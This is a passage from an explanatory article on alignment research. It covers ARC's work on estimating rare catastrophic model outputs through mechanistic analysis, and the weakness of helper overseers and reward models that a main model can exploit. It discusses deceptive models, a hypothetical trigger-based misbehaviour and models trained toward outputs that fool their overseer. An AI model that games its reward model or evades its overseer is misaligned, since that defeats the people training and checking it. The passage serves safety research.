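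Developers can also train a model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training, because the estimate comes from inputs that cause the failure. Activation extrapolation, like relaxed adversarial training, has the advantage of not needing such inputs.

Both kinds of estimate require a formal description of the inputs and a formal test for the bad output. Wu and Hilton studied only single-token outputs, which developers could filter out, and inputs whose tokens are drawn independently. To detect deception, they suggest using a distribution that gives every possible deployment input some probability. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that a model could not meet it by accident.

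But a wide distribution may be a poor guide to deployment. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, two random 309-digit numbers would trigger the misbehavior with a probability below one in $10^{617}$. A penalty proportional to that probability would have no effect on training. Relaxed adversarial training handles this case better because the overseer estimates how likely the factors are to appear in deployment.

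### Can analysing the weights compete with sampling?

In November 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* set a more precise goal. The plan starts with a "catastrophe detector", perhaps a team of AI models that investigates another model's outputs. An adversary looks for a distribution of inputs on which the detector often raises the alarm, and training then makes the alarm less likely on that distribution. This requires good estimates of very small probabilities, which ARC hopes to get from the model's structure. For example, if the alarm requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is $10^{-18}$. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million samples, while observing the alarm would take about $10^{18}$.

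ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that analysis can always do at least as well as sampling. Given a short explanation of a network's structure, some estimator should take no longer than running the network on $N$ random inputs and have a squared error of at most

$$\frac{\text{variance of the network's output}}{N},$$

which is the average squared error of sampling. The explanation could simply contain the answer, so the full version asks for this accuracy on average over randomly chosen questions about the network.

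The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a word that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, this means it may never assume that inputs it hasn't examined behave like those it has. Suppose the estimator has examined 100 of a network's $2^n$ possible inputs and the network outputs 1 on all of them. If its only information about the rest is an initial guess that they average 0, it must estimate the network's average output as $100/2^n$, while sampling would give 1. This rule matters for deception because a deceptive model's behaviour on examined inputs is poor evidence of its behaviour on the others.

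The principle alone doesn't guarantee anything about rare catastrophes. An event with probability $p$ has a variance of about $p$, so the allowed squared error is about $p/N$. An estimator that always outputs zero has a squared error of $p^2$, which is smaller whenever $p$ is below about $1/N$. Requiring the right order of magnitude for every network would be too strong, because the estimator would then have to distinguish a 3-SAT formula with no solution from one with a single solution. ARC hopes that mechanistic estimators that match sampling on all networks will do far better than sampling on trained ones, because training creates structure that the estimators can use.

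So far, the successes are on random networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) describes an algorithm that estimates a network's average output without running the network. The algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, the averages, variances and correlations of the neurons' values. For example, if a neuron's weighted sum follows a standard bell curve, its average output after a ReLU is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40.

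On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm was more accurate than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations, over seven orders of magnitude in that number. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth as many operations. Using about as much computation as $N$ samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30%. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives the theoretical guarantee, which holds on average over random weights as the layers become very wide.

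ARC has similar algorithms for other random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) estimates several quantities, including the share of variable settings that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula. In June, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms for random networks, starting with networks that have eight hidden layers.

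A stronger ARC conjecture has since failed. It held that some mechanistic estimator always keeps the sum of its errors over $N$ finite. Sampling does not, because its error shrinks like $1/N$ and the sum $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ grows without limit. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reports that several estimators achieve a finite sum, but that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture. The original principle requires only that an estimator match sampling, so it remains open.

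None of this yet works for trained networks in general. The algorithm for random networks tracks simple correlations between neurons, but training can make particular complicated ones important. ARC wants to give the estimator advice about which correlations to track and to update that advice at every training step. In June 2026, Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

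Christiano describes the research as two bets: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He thinks the first is very likely true but gives the second less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

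### Overseers that a model can fool

ARC's plan also needs a detector that the model can't fool. Many other alignment methods have a similar need, because they use a helper model to train or check the main one. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argued in 2023 that a lack of robustness does the most harm in these helper models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, a reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and the main model trains to get high scores from it. If some bad outputs get high scores, training will tend to push the main model toward them.

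Finding them may be easy. FAR.AI's attack on the Go program KataGo took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of games against a superhuman version. According to the essay, the risk is high wherever the helper's score is the training signal, as the overseer's score is in relaxed adversarial training. The risk is lower for a tool that only inspects the finished model. But developers are unlikely to abandon an expensive model that fails one inspection, and each time they adjust the training and try again, the model gets another chance to pass for the wrong reasons.

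Some readers replied that a reward model only has to be roughly right about what the main model currently produces, not about every possible output. If people keep rating new outputs, they will see each exploit and mark it down, and the reward model will learn from the correction. On this view, poor robustness just means that training needs more human ratings, and larger models have so far needed fewer. The argument assumes that people can recognise a bad output.

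The other side answered that the number of corrections could be enormous, since ordinary adversarial training also corrects one failure after another and still leaves models vulnerable. Human ratings might also arrive too slowly when a model has to learn abilities that people don't have. Rewarding bad behaviour even briefly could strengthen a part of the model that later corrections only make harder to detect. One suggested remedy is to return the main model to an earlier version after every correction and retrain it with the improved reward model, so that the final version is never rewarded for the exploit. This would need much more training and feedback.

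How serious the problem is depends on how much robustness the overseer needs. FAR.AI counts robustness as solved if nobody can in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if attackers can still cause limited losses. Even by this low standard, its 2023 essay gave only a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. Based on these subjective guesses, FAR.AI favoured research on alignment methods that still work when their helper models are vulnerable.

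*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that some models cannot be made safe by external filters that use much less compute than the model. The result leaves open methods that use the model's internals.
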